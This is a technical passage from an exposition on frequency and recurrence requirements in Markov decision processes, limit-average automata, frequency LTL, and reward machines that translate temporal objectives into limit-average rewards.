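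Linear programs have optimal solutions with no more non-zero variables than independent constraints. Without frequency requirements, such a solution uses one action in each state that the agent keeps visiting, so the agent never has to randomise. Each frequency requirement adds one constraint and so makes randomisation necessary in at most one more state.

For example, suppose an agent is at its desk or at its charger and chooses at each step where to spend the next one. It starts at the desk, earns 1 for each step there, and must charge at least 25% of the time. The memoryless policies without coin tosses give these shares:

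| At the desk | At the charger | Working | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay or return | 1 | 0 |
| Leave | Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | Return | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best of these policies that meets the requirement works half the time, while the linear program's optimum is 0.75. One optimal solution assigns 0.5 of the steps to staying at the desk, 0.25 to leaving it and 0.25 to returning from the charger. At each step at the desk, the agent then leaves with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and it always returns after one step at the charger, so it averages three working steps per charging step. A deterministic policy with memory does equally well by counting three steps at the desk before each charge.

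The program has another optimal solution, with a share of 0.75 for staying at the desk, 0.25 for staying at the charger and none for travel. A memoryless policy built from this solution stays at the desk forever and never charges. The model does not quite fit the simplest case, because an agent that stays wherever it is has two recurrent classes, and the balance equations do not ensure that it can get from one to the other.

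*Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a single agent, a policy with given long-run frequencies can be found in polynomial time, and that memoryless randomised policies come arbitrarily close to every achievable combination of frequencies. But some combinations need infinite memory to achieve exactly. For example, suppose an agent should divide its time equally between two places and spend a share of exactly zero at a third place it passes through between them. A memoryless policy that rarely moves can make the third share as small as the designer likes, but to make it zero, the agent has to move with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time.

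When a policy can end up in several recurrent classes, the program needs a second set of variables. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses Hordijk and Kallenberg's version, in which these variables track how probability flows from the initial distribution to the states where the agent settles. The resulting frequencies are averages over runs, so a designer who cares about individual runs also has to require that a run meets its payoff threshold with at least a given probability. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives algorithms that maximise the expected mean payoff subject to such a guarantee, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

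The program is harder to write down when policies can't randomize. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) looks for deterministic policies that meet both frequency bounds and an LTL formula. Its program adds binary variables that mark the recurrent states, and flow variables that follow the policy's transitions.

The problem is even harder with several agents. Jonáš and colleagues consider technicians who inspect machines, where simultaneous visits to the same machine count once. Suppose there are two machines, and a technician may stay at machine 1 but must leave machine 2 after one step. Two technicians who alternate in opposite phase cover both machines at every step. If both instead pause at machine 1 with some positive probability, however small, their positions become independent in the long run. Each is at machine 2 at most half the time, so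 machine 2 has no technician at least a quarter of the time. When the probability of pausing is small, the frequency of each technician's visits hardly changes, but the joint coverage of machine 2 drops from 1 to at most 0.75. Jonáš and colleagues prove that for two or more agents, deciding whether a given level of coverage is achievable is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, depending on the variant.

### A threshold that no finite automaton can express

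Compare the requirement "the frequency of a is 1" with the persistence requirement "from some step on, always a". Persistence implies frequency 1, but the converse fails. In the sequence

a b aa b aaa b aaaa b …

the label b occurs infinitely often. After k blocks there are k b's among k(k + 1)/2 + k letters, a share of 2/(k + 3), which tends to zero. The frequency of a is therefore 1.

No finite automaton recognises exactly the sequences in which a has frequency 1. Büchi showed that two omega-regular sets are equal if they contain the same ultimately periodic sequences, which are those that eventually repeat one finite block forever. In such a sequence, a has frequency 1 exactly when the repeated block consists only of a's, which is also exactly when persistence holds. If the frequency requirement were omega-regular, it would therefore equal persistence, but the sequence above shows that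 the two differ.

Thresholds below 1 can also define properties that finite automata cannot recognise. Suppose a deterministic automaton with n states recognised "the frequency of a is at least 1/2". It would accept the sequence that repeats n a's followed by n b's. While reading n b's, it must visit some state twice, so each block of b's contains a loop. Repeating that loop once more in every block does not change which states the automaton visits infinitely often, so it still accepts. But each block now has more b's than a's, which puts the frequency of a below 1/2.

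The Borel hierarchy gives a more precise measure of the difference. It ranks sets of infinite sequences by how many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" their definitions need, starting from conditions that a finite beginning can settle:

- Reachability ("there is a step with the label") and safety ("every step is free of the label") are at level one.
- Recurrence is at level two, because for every step there must be a later one with the label. Persistence is at level two as well, since there must be a step after which every step has the label.
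- "The frequency of a is 1" is at level three: for every ε > 0 there is a step after which every running average is above 1 − ε.

A set is complete for a level if it is as complex as any set at that level, so it has no simpler definition. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the frequency-1 requirement is complete for level three. The requirement is therefore not omega-regular, because every omega-regular set is a Boolean combination of level-two sets and no such combination can be complete for level three. However, the cut-point language of a deterministic limit-average automaton is omega-regular if the threshold is isolated, meaning that every sequence's value is at least some fixed distance from it.

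Under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP, frequency 1 and persistence still coincide with probability 1, because every state in a recurrent class has a positive share μ(s), so a label with frequency 1 must hold in all of them. The two requirements can differ only when the policy has infinite memory.

### Combining two averages

Chatterjee and colleagues also show that the limit average of a single deterministic automaton cannot always express the smaller of two limit averages, the larger, or their sum. The frequencies of two letters a and b, in sequences made up only of these letters, are a counterexample in all three cases.

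For the maximum, suppose an automaton with n states outputs rewards whose limit average is the larger of the frequencies of a and b. A sequence that ends in a's forever has value 1, so every loop that reads only a's must have an average reward of 1. The sequence that repeats n a's and 2n b's has value 2/3. Each block of a's contains a loop, and repeating that loop once more in every block adds rewards that average 1. This raises the automaton's average above 2/3, but the extra a's lower the larger frequency. If n is 10 and each loop uses all ten a's, the new sequence repeats 20 a's and 20 b's. Its larger frequency is 0.5, but the automaton gives it 30/40 = 0.75.

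The automaton cannot express the minimum of the two frequencies. If no loop that reads only a's or only b's has a positive total reward, the automaton gives an average of at most 2/5 to a sequence of long, equal blocks of a's and b's, although the smaller frequency is 1/2. If some loop of a's has a positive total reward, the automaton gives a positive value to a sequence that eventually repeats that loop forever, although the frequency of b is 0. The same argument works for loops of b's.

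The frequencies of a and b add up to 1 in every ultimately periodic sequence, so every loop of an automaton that computes their sum must have an average reward of 1, and so must every run. But *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives a sequence in which a and b both have lower frequency 0. It alternates between blocks of a's and b's, each as long as the square of everything before it: 1 a, 1 b, 4 a's, 36 b's, 1,764 a's and so on. The share of each letter keeps falling back towards zero, so the sum of the two limit averages is 0.

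The weighted sums of rewards used for the server and the motor remain valid despite this. Adding two rewards at each step and then averaging gives a single limit average, which equals the sum of the separate limit averages whenever those averages converge, as they do with probability 1 under a finite-memory policy. When the separate averages oscillate, the combined limit average can be larger than their sum.

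The limits on combination matter even with two frequency requirements. Suppose an agent that can work, charge or idle must work at least 40% of the time and also charge at least 40% of the time. No reward machine with a single threshold can express this. One routine might have 3 working steps, 5 charging and 2 idle, and another 5 working, 3 charging and 2 idle. Repeating either routine forever violates the requirement, so its average must be below the threshold, whatever the machine's memory state at the start. If the agent alternates between very long, equal stretches of the two routines, the machine's average stays below the threshold, because each stretch is so long that switching has a negligible effect on the average. But the agent now works 40% of the time and charges 40% of the time, so it meets the requirement.

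The remedy is to keep a vector of limit averages on the same run, each with its own threshold. This adds only one inequality per requirement to the linear program, but there may be no single best policy. Brázdil and colleagues point out that two policies can be incomparable when each is better on a different average, and they therefore compute the whole set of achievable vectors.

Mean-payoff automaton expressions are another way to keep several averages. An expression combines the values of deterministic limit-average automata, each using either the lower or the upper limit, by maximum, minimum and sum. The class is closed under these operations and under negation, which turns lower limits into upper limits. The joint requirement above becomes "the minimum of (working share − 0.4) and (charging share − 0.4) is at least 0". Algorithms can decide whether some sequence reaches a given value,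 whether all do, and whether one expression is always at most another. They compute the set of all vectors of values that the component automata can produce. For the frequencies of a and b, periodic sequences produce only points on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and oscillating sequences add the rest of the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

Mean-payoff automaton expressions have the advantage that they can be compared algorithmically, while the same comparison is undecidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata. Software has lagged behind the theory. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that handles limit-average automata and lists mean-payoff automaton expressions as future work.

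### Temporal logic with frequencies

LTL can express that a server answers every request, but not that failures are rare. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, study an extension with an operator Gᵖ. The formula Gᵖφ holds on a run if the share of the first n steps from which φ holds has a lower limit of at least p as n grows. This condition is a threshold on a limit average, except that φ can be any formula, including one about the future such as "the server eventually answers this request".

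Their example is a network service that must go down for maintenance from time to time. The formula □◇m ∧ G⁰·⁹⁵(q → ○r) requires that maintenance (m) happen infinitely often and that, at 95% of steps, any query (q) get a response (r) at the next step. Steps without a query count toward the 95%, so if half of all steps bring a query, the formula allows one query in ten to go unanswered. A designer who wants 95% of queries answered needs the weighted rewards from the start of this section.

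Forejt and Krčál give an algorithm that computes the probability of any formula in the logic on a Markov chain. It starts with an innermost Gᵖφ, where φ is ordinary LTL. For each recurrent class, it multiplies each state's share μ(s) by the probability that φ holds from s, and adds up the products. If the sum is at least p, almost every run that enters the class satisfies Gᵖφ. The algorithm then replaces Gᵖφ with "the run eventually enters such a class" and continues outwards. For example, if the robot always drives to the office and φ is "the next step is not on the stairs", then φ holds with probability 0.9 from the hall and 1 from the office and the stairs. The sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95, so G⁰·⁹⁵φ holds.

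The proof is harder than the algorithm, because whether φ holds at one step can depend on whether it holds at another. If φ is "eventually a", its truth at step 100 implies its truth at step 1. The usual law of large numbers requires independent events, so Forejt and Krčál use a version for events whose correlation fades quickly as the steps get further apart. The running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same as for their LTL problem.

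In an MDP, the agent's choices make the problem harder. Forejt and Krčál show how to find the maximum probability when every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to labels. Even then, the agent may need infinite memory. For example, if the service must respond with frequency 1 and still go down infinitely often, the agent has to schedule maintenance ever more rarely.

*Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) allows any frequency bound, with lower or upper limits, as long as "until" does not occur inside □ or a frequency operator. In one example, a server receives its role in a message at startup. A load balancer must forward requests and get confirmations with frequency 0.99, and a worker must process requests within two steps with frequency 0.85. The algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton whose acceptance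 condition includes limit-average thresholds, and forms the product with the MDP. It then finds the parts of the product where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the condition with probability 1, and maximises the probability of reaching them.

An older logic of the same name puts the frequency on "until" instead. In the version by Bollig, Decker and Leucker, φ U^≥r ψ holds if ψ holds at some later step and at least a fraction r of the steps before it satisfy φ. In the sequence c b a a b b c c c …, for example, the formula a U^≥1/2 b holds at the start, because two of the four letters before the b in fifth place are a's. They stated in 2012 that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable. Paul Gastin pointed out a flaw in their proof, and their 2020 erratum repairs it.

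The two logics differ in what they can count. Frequency-until can check that two counts are equal, because if at least half the letters in a finite stretch belong to one set and at least half belong to a disjoint set, then each set accounts for exactly half. This is enough to simulate a two-counter machine, whose halting problem is undecidable. The operator Gᵖ cannot make this check, because a limit average does not depend on any finite stretch.

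In *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026) study frequencies in series whose length is fixed in advance. Their logic can express whether a target frequency is still attainable after the outcomes so far. In their example, an image generator should produce three men and three women in six pictures of engineers. The target is still attainable after three men in a row but not after four. When the length is fixed, the first outcomes in a series can therefore refute a claim about a frequency.

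## Visits that never stop but become ever rarer

Suppose a label b holds only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It holds infinitely often, so the run meets the recurrence requirement □◇b. But b holds only 10 times in the first thousand steps, 20 times in the first million and 30 times in the first billion. The fraction of steps with b falls from 1% to 0.002% to 0.000003%. A label has vanishing frequency if, like b, it holds infinitely often but the fraction of steps at which it holds tends to 0.

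If each b has reward R and every other step has reward 0, the average reward after t steps is R times the number of b's so far, divided by t. The number of b's grows like log₂ t, so the average tends to 0 for every R, just as it does in a run where b never holds. If b marks the charger, no bonus gives a robot that returns at ever longer intervals a higher limit average than one that stops returning. Similarly, no penalty for being on the stairs lowers the limit average of a robot that keeps slipping onto them, as long as the slips become rare enough.

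The gaps don't have to double. If b holds at the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., it holds about √t times in t steps, so its frequency is again 0. The frequency is also 0 if b holds at the primes, but the fraction of steps at which b holds falls very slowly, roughly as 1/ln t. Primes make up 7.8% of the first million numbers and still 5.1% of the first billion, so someone who watched a billion steps would have little reason to suspect that the limit is zero.

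Chance can also produce vanishing frequencies. Suppose b holds at step n with probability 1/n, independently of the other steps. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, b then occurs infinitely often with probability 1. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the sum of the probabilities converges, so b almost surely occurs only finitely often. The first million steps contain about 14.4 b's on average in the first process and 1.6 in the second. The long-run frequency of b is 0 in both, so a reward on b gives them the same score, although the first meets the recurrence requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

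### Requests that thin out

The previous section's 95% requirement on the server has the same weakness. Suppose requests arrive at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the server answers none of them. The running average is then −0.0095 after a thousand steps and −0.000019 after a million. Its limit is 0, so the run meets the threshold of 0.

A strict threshold of "more than 0" doesn't help. It rejects the server that answers nothing, but it also rejects one that answers every request immediately. That server gains 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 per request, but with requests this rare, its limit average is also 0, because the limit average divides by the number of steps, not the number of requests.

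### No threshold defines recurrence

A reward scheme with memory can raise the limit average of a run that visits b regularly, but the limit average can still be 0 if the visits become ever rarer. For example, a reward machine could give 1 at every b and at each of the next 999 steps, and 0 at all other steps. A run with a b every thousand steps then has a limit average of 1, instead of the 0.001 it would have if only b were rewarded. But if b holds at the powers of two, each b contributes at most 1,000 to the sum, so the average after t steps is at most about 1,000 · log₂ t / t, which tends to 0.

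No deterministic limit-average automaton with finitely many states can define recurrence by a threshold, as the following argument shows. Suppose such an automaton has n states and reads a letter at each step, b if the label holds and a if it doesn't. Suppose also that some threshold η defines recurrence, so that a run's limit average is at least η exactly when b occurs infinitely often.

A cycle is a path through the automaton that returns to its starting state without repeating any other state. For every reachable cycle on which the automaton reads only a's, some run reaches the cycle and then repeats it forever. That run has finitely many b's, so its limit average, which is the average of the cycle, must be below η. There are finitely many such cycles, so the largest of their averages, m, is also below η.

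Now consider again the run

a b aa b aaa b aaaa b …

in which b never stops but the blocks of a's keep growing. In a long block of a's, the automaton enters a cycle after fewer than n steps, goes round it as often as it can, and leaves fewer than n steps of an unfinished round. Complete rounds average at most m. The other steps in the block, together with the b that follows it, number at most 2n. If W is the largest reward in absolute value, each of these steps exceeds m by at most 2W, so each block exceeds an average of m by a total of at most K = 4nW, however long it is. After k blocks the run is k(k + 3)/2 steps long, and its running average is at most

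m + kK / (k(k + 3)/2) = m + 2K/(k + 3).

The bound tends to m, which is below η. The automaton therefore rejects a run in which b occurs infinitely often.

If the automaton accepts only values strictly above η, the b-free cycles must have averages of at most η. The run above then also has a limit average of at most η, so the automaton again rejects it.

A non-strict threshold fails worse than a strict one because it wrongly rejects even some periodic runs. If a b follows every j a's, the average is at most m + K/(j + 1), which is below η once j is large enough. For example, with reward 1 on b and η = 0.01, the automaton rejects every run that repeats b at a fixed interval of more than 100 steps. The strict threshold "more than 0" accepts all of these runs, since 1/(j + 1) is positive for every j. It wrongly rejects only runs in which b recurs but the lower limit of its running frequency is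 zero.

### No deterministic threshold defines persistence

By a similar argument, no threshold on a deterministic limit-average automaton defines "b occurs only finitely often". A run that eventually repeats a b-free cycle forever satisfies this property, so every such cycle must have an average of at least η. Let m be the smallest of these averages. In the run with growing blocks of a's, the total weight of each block is at most K below m times its length, so the running average is at least m minus a term that tends to 0. The limit average is therefore at least m, and hence at least η, so the automaton accepts a run in which b occurs infinitely often.

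The automaton therefore rejects some runs that satisfy recurrence and accepts some that violate persistence. For example, a robot that must eventually stay off the stairs for good can meet any such threshold while returning to them forever, but ever more rarely.

### Automata with a choice of paths

Both theorems come from *Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2008). The paper proves the recurrence result even for nondeterministic automata, which score a run by its best path (Theorem 13). The proof still works because any path through a block of a's can be reduced to a bounded number of steps by repeatedly removing its innermost cycles. Each removed cycle is b-free and so averages at most m.

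For persistence, the restriction to deterministic automata is necessary (Theorem 12). Chatterjee and colleagues give a nondeterministic automaton with three states that expresses "b only finitely often":

- The automaton starts in a waiting state, where every step has reward 0. At any step it may stay there or move to a trusting state.
- In the trusting state, every a has reward 1. A b leads to a failed state.
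- In the failed state, every step has reward 0 forever.

If b eventually stops, a path that moves to the trusting state after the last b has a limit average of 1. If b never stops, every path has a limit average of 0. The deterministic argument does not apply because only the best path determines a word's value, so the b-free cycle at the waiting state can have a low average without lowering that value. Some nondeterministic limit-average automata therefore have no deterministic equivalent.

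A reward machine is deterministic and its rewards depend only on the past, so it cannot pick the best path afterwards. But a designer could give the agent an extra action that announces "no more b's", with reward 1 per step from the announcement until the next b and 0 otherwise. The expected limit average is then the probability that the agent makes a true announcement. If the agent knows the transition probabilities of a finite MDP, it can wait until it reaches a part of the environment where it can avoid b forever, and then announce. The highest achievable expected limit average therefore equals the highest achievable probability of persistence. Recurrence has no such moment, because there is no step after which the requirement is certain to hold whatever labels follow.

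Unbounded memory would also solve the problem. Suppose a machine counts the b's and gives reward k/(k + 1) at each step, where k is the count so far. If b occurs infinitely often, the rewards tend to 1, and so does their average. If b stops after k occurrences, the limit average is k/(k + 1), which is less than 1. The threshold 1 therefore defines recurrence exactly, even when b holds only at the powers of two. Recurrence is at level two of the Borel hierarchy, and thresholds on limit averages reach level three. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that some continuous translation from recurrence to limit averages must therefore exist, but that, by their theorem, no finite automaton can carry it out.

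### When the average prefers frequent visits to certain ones

We can compare recurrence with a limit average by looking at sets of runs, but in reinforcement learning it is more practical to compare policies. A reward scheme might misjudge some runs and still have the right optimal policies.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, bet and patrol. After a bet, b holds at every step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never holds. On patrol, b is certain to hold at every tenth step. With reward 1 on b, the scores are:

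| Action | Expected limit average | Probability that b recurs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patrol | 0.1 | 1 |

The bet has the higher average, but the patrol does better on the recurrence requirement. Increasing the reward on b multiplies both averages by the same factor, so the bet's average remains higher.

A machine with memory can fix the problem in this example. If it gives reward 1 at every b and at each of the next nine steps, the patrol scores 1 and the bet still scores 0.9. But in an environment where the patrol visits b only once every 1,000 steps, it scores 0.01. A bet that succeeds with probability 0.02 then scores twice as much, even though the patrol never fails.

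### No abstract reward machine works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that for every abstract reward machine with limit-average rewards, there is an MDP in which some reward-optimal policy does not maximise the probability that b occurs infinitely often (Theorem 3). The proof assumes that a machine works in every MDP and then constructs an MDP where it fails.

They first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which does not change the resulting ranking of policies. They then discard any machine states that no label sequence can reach. A cycle of the machine is called full if b holds at every step and empty if b holds at none.

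1. Every full cycle must have a higher average than every empty one. To see this, take an environment where one action produces labels that drive the machine round a chosen full cycle forever, and another action does the same for an empty cycle. One policy meets the requirement with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. If the empty cycle had an average at least as high, a policy that always fails would be reward-optimal. There are finitely many cycles, so some fixed ε > 0 separates the averages of all full cycles from those of all empty ones.

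2. The machine has a group of states that it cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Starting in this group, let the machine read steps without b until a state u repeats. The machine has then found an empty cycle at u, of length k say. From u it can also read one b and find its way back to u, since it cannot leave the group. Let k′ be the length of this detour.

3. Now let the machine go round the empty cycle m times, take the detour once, and repeat this forever. The detour's rewards are at most 1 per step, so the average is at most that of the empty cycle plus k′/(mk + k′). For large enough m, this last term is at most ε/2. Label b recurs forever, but the average is still at least ε/2 below that of any full cycle.

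4. The final environment has two actions. One leads with some probability p < 1 to a full cycle and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds. The other leads with certainty to the repeating pattern from step 3. If p is close enough to 1, p times the average of the full cycle exceeds the average of the pattern by at least ε/4. The machine therefore gives the risky action a higher score, although it meets the requirement only with probability p and the other action meets it with probability 1.

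For the machine that gives reward 1 at b and at each of the next nine steps, full cycles average 1 and the empty cycle averages 0, so ε is 1. If b occurs once in every 1,000 steps, the average is 0.01, as in the patrol example.

The same construction works for persistence, except that empty cycles must now have higher averages than full ones. One action leads to an empty cycle with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a full one, while the other leads to the pattern with rare b's. If the b's are rare enough, the pattern's average is so close to the empty cycle's that the second action earns a higher expected average from the machine, even though it meets "b only finitely often" with probability 0 and the first action meets it with probability 1/2. For example, with reward −1 on each slip, a robot that slips at every hundredth step forever scores −0.01. This is more than the expected score of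 −0.02 for a robot that stops slipping for good with probability 0.98 and otherwise slips at every step.

The environments in these proofs are finite and the gaps between b's are fixed, so no label recurs with vanishing frequency. The machine fails because someone can choose the gap after seeing the machine. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine designed for one particular state space. Alur and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether a general translation to such machines exists. Le and colleagues later solved the problem with machines that see the environment's states.

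### How far finite memory closes the gap

In a finite MDP, a policy needs infinite memory to make a label b occur infinitely often with a frequency that tends to 0. Under a finite-memory policy, the run almost surely enters and stays in a recurrent class, where every state has a positive frequency. If b occurs infinitely often, it holds in at least one of those states, so its frequency is positive. Under such policies, "b occurs infinitely often" and "the frequency of b is more than 0" therefore have the same probability.

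If b has reward 1 and every other step has reward 0, maximising the probability that the limit average is more than 0 is a correct objective for recurrence (infinitely many b's), even if the agent may use infinite memory. A run with a positive limit average contains infinitely many b's, so this probability is never higher than the probability of recurrence. By a standard result, every finite MDP has a memoryless policy that achieves the highest possible probability of recurrence, and for that policy the two probabilities are equal. The two maxima are therefore equal, and every policy that is optimal for "more than 0" is also optimal for recurrence.

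Theorem 3 does not contradict this, because it concerns the expected average rather than the probability of meeting a threshold. In the patrol example, both actions have positive averages when they succeed, so the probability that the average exceeds 0 is 0.9 for the bet and 1 for the patrol. But a learner has only finite data, which cannot distinguish a frequency of zero from a very small positive one.

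A positive threshold would give the learner some margin, but no positive threshold works in every environment. Suppose the agent waits in a state that it leaves with probability p at each step, makes a one-step visit to b, and returns. The average wait is 1/p steps, so b holds at one step in every 1/p + 1, which is a frequency of

1/(1/p + 1) = p/(1 + p).

Label b recurs with probability 1 both when p = 0.1 and when p = 0.001, but its frequency is about 0.091 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. A threshold of 0.01 therefore accepts the first and rejects the second. Any threshold η > 0 has the same problem, because it rejects environments with 0 < p < η even though b still recurs with probability 1.

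A designer who knows the transition probabilities can pick a threshold that is small enough for one environment. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and each has finitely many recurrent classes, so b has a smallest positive frequency η among them. One of these policies maximises the probability of recurrence, and whenever b recurs under it, the frequency of b is at least η. Any policy that maximises the probability of meeting the threshold "at least η" therefore also maximises the probability of recurrence, for the same reason as with "more than 0". Some policies that meet the recurrence requirement still miss the threshold. For example, an agent with a large enough counter can visit b at fixed intervals longer than 1/η steps.

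For persistence, the corresponding objective gives reward −1 to b and requires a limit average of at least 0. Under any finite-memory policy, the probability of meeting this threshold equals the probability that b occurs only finitely often. With infinite memory, a robot that could stay parked forever can instead keep visiting the stairs (b) at ever longer intervals. This policy is optimal for the limit-average objective because it meets the threshold with probability 1, but it satisfies the persistence requirement with probability 0.

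Excluding infinite memory can leave both players without a winning strategy. *Extending finite-memory determinacy by Boolean combination of winning conditions* (2018) lists the combination of mean payoff and parity among those that do not preserve finite-memory determinacy, the property that in every game one player can win with finite memory.

### Isolated thresholds and the component where a run settles

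Latching machines can express reachability and safety exactly, but not recurrence, and a theorem about isolated thresholds explains why. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a deterministic limit-average automaton accepts an omega-regular set of runs if its threshold is isolated, meaning that no run scores close to it. Their proof also shows what this set looks like (Theorem 3.5).

Two states of the automaton are in the same component if each can be reached from the other. A run that leaves a component can never return to it, so every run eventually stays in one component. Let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the lowest and highest averages of any cycle in component i, which Karp's algorithm computes efficiently.

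Every value between mᵢ and Mᵢ is the limit average of some run. For example, if a component has one cycle with average 0.2 and another with average 0.6, a run can achieve 0.3 by spending about 3k steps on the low cycle and k steps on the high one in round k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rounds get longer but the paths between the cycles do not, so the paths don't affect the limit, and the average tends to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

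An isolated threshold therefore cannot lie between mᵢ and Mᵢ for any component. Each component lies entirely above or entirely below the threshold, and the automaton accepts a run exactly when the run settles in a component above the threshold. An ordinary finite automaton can check this by testing whether the run visits those components' states infinitely often.

| Machine | Averages in each component | Isolated threshold |
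|---|---|---|
| Latch for reachability | 0 before the goal, 1 after it | 1/2 |
| Latch for safety | 1 before the violation, 0 after it | 1/2 |
| Exactly one visit to the petrol station | 0 before any visit, 1 after one, 0 after two or more | 1/2 |
| Reward 1 on b, no memory | Everything from 0 to 1 in a single component | None between 0 and 1 |

A latch works because a single event moves the machine from one component to another, and each component has only one possible average. This method fails for recurrence. Once the machine is in a component it cannot leave, an isolated threshold makes it either accept every continuation or reject every one. But b may still hold at every later step or at none, and the machine must accept the first continuation and reject the second.

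By the same reasoning, an isolated threshold on a machine that reads only labels cannot define any prefix-independent requirement on the labels, except the trivial ones that all runs or no runs meet. A non-trivial prefix-independent requirement depends only on how the run continues, so both verdicts remain possible after any finite prefix. This limit applies even though the limit average is itself prefix-independent in the rewards. Such a threshold can define combinations of reachability and safety, such as "at least one visit to the petrol station and never a second".

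Thresholds that are not isolated can define more sets of runs, but small errors in the rewards can change which runs are accepted. Suppose the reward is 1 on b and 0 elsewhere, and the machine accepts a run if its limit average is more than 0. It then accepts every run in which b has positive frequency. If the reward for the other steps is 0.000001 instead of 0, it accepts every run, even those without b. If that reward is −0.000001, it rejects runs in which b holds less than about once in a million steps. An isolated threshold avoids this problem because changing every reward by at most ε changes the limit average by at most ε.

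Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds for nondeterministic limit-average automata, but it extends to the mean-payoff automaton expressions of the previous section.

The argument against recurrence assumes that any label can come next at any time. In a particular environment, many label sequences are impossible, and a machine that tracks the environment's states can use this.

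## Reward machines that encode temporal requirements as limit averages

Alur and colleagues proved that no label-only machine expresses recurrence, but they left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le and colleagues, 2024), the source of the petrol-station example, shows that every omega-regular requirement, including recurrence, has an optimality-preserving translation to such a machine with limit-average rewards (Theorem 12). A designer can build the machine without knowing the transition probabilities.

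Earlier translations had a parameter whose correct value depended on the environment's probabilities. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives one such translation, as described by Alur and colleagues. For the requirement that b occur infinitely often, it ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ after each b, and the agent maximises the probability that the run ends. If b recurs forever, the run ends with probability 1. A run with only 100 b's violates the requirement but still ends with probability 1 − λ¹⁰⁰, which is 63% for λ = 0.99. A λ closer to 1 lowers this probability, but how close it has to be depends on the environment.

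The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result for label-only machines. That proof fixes the machine first and then constructs an environment where b is too rare for it. Le and colleagues instead start from the states and actions and build the machine to suit them. Even then b can be very rare, because each attempt may have only a tiny probability of reaching it. Their machine therefore rewards every step at which the agent follows a fixed pattern of actions that almost surely produces b again and again, rather than rewarding b itself.

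### End components

Le and colleagues represent the requirement with a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. One pair is enough for "the charger infinitely often and the stairs only finitely often". A contains the state the automaton enters after the charger label, and R contains the state it enters after the stairs label. Each state of the product is again a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state.

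An end component of the product is a set T of its states, together with a non-empty set of permitted actions for each state in T, such that

- no permitted action can lead out of T, and
- the agent can get from any state in T to any other by permitted actions.

In the delivery robot's building, the hall and the charger form an end component if the robot may only wait, drive to the charger, stay there or return. If it may also drive to the office, T must include the office and the stairs too.

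Under any policy, even one with infinite memory, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. For example, if an action has a 1% chance of leading out of a set, a run that takes this action infinitely often will, with probability 1, leave the set infinitely often.

An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from Aᵢ and none from Rᵢ. An agent that keeps using all the permitted actions then meets the requirement. But the agent could instead stay in a smaller end component within it that has no state from Aᵢ. Le and colleagues therefore use accepting simple end components, which permit exactly one action in each state. When the agent follows these actions, its states form a Markov chain whose only recurrent class is T, the component's set of states. Almost every run then visits every state in T infinitely often, including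 at least one in Aᵢ.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one (Lemma 20). If a state has at least two permitted actions, one of them starts a path to a state in Aᵢ that does not pass through the first state again. We keep this action, drop another, and discard any states that the agent can no longer reach. This leaves a smaller accepting end component, and repeating the procedure eventually leaves one action per state.

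### Rewards for following one pattern

Le and colleagues give a two-state example that shows why the machine cannot just reward the agent for being in an accepting end component. In state s₀, action b keeps the agent there and action a leads to s₁. From s₁, action a leads back to s₀. The requirement is to visit s₁ infinitely often. The two states with all their actions form an accepting end component, so a reward of 1 for every step inside it gives every policy a limit average of 1, including the policy that chooses b forever and never visits s₁.

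The only accepting simple end component permits action a in both states. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent chooses b, then moves to a sink state where the reward is 0 forever. The policy that alternates between s₀ and s₁ scores 1, and the policy that always chooses b scores 0.

For the general construction, first suppose that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The construction has four steps:

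1. List accepting simple end components C₁, …, Cₙ that together cover every product state belonging to any such component. One per product state is always enough.
2. Assign to each covered state the action from the lowest-numbered component that contains it.
3. Let the machine's memory follow the Rabin automaton. Give a reward of 1 for every step that starts in a covered state, and 0 for every other step.
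4. If the agent takes any other action than the assigned one in a covered state, move to a sink state with reward 0 forever.

The numbering matters because components can overlap. An action from C₅ may lead to a state that also belongs to C₂, where the agent must follow C₂. The component number never rises, so an agent that follows the assigned actions eventually stays in one component.

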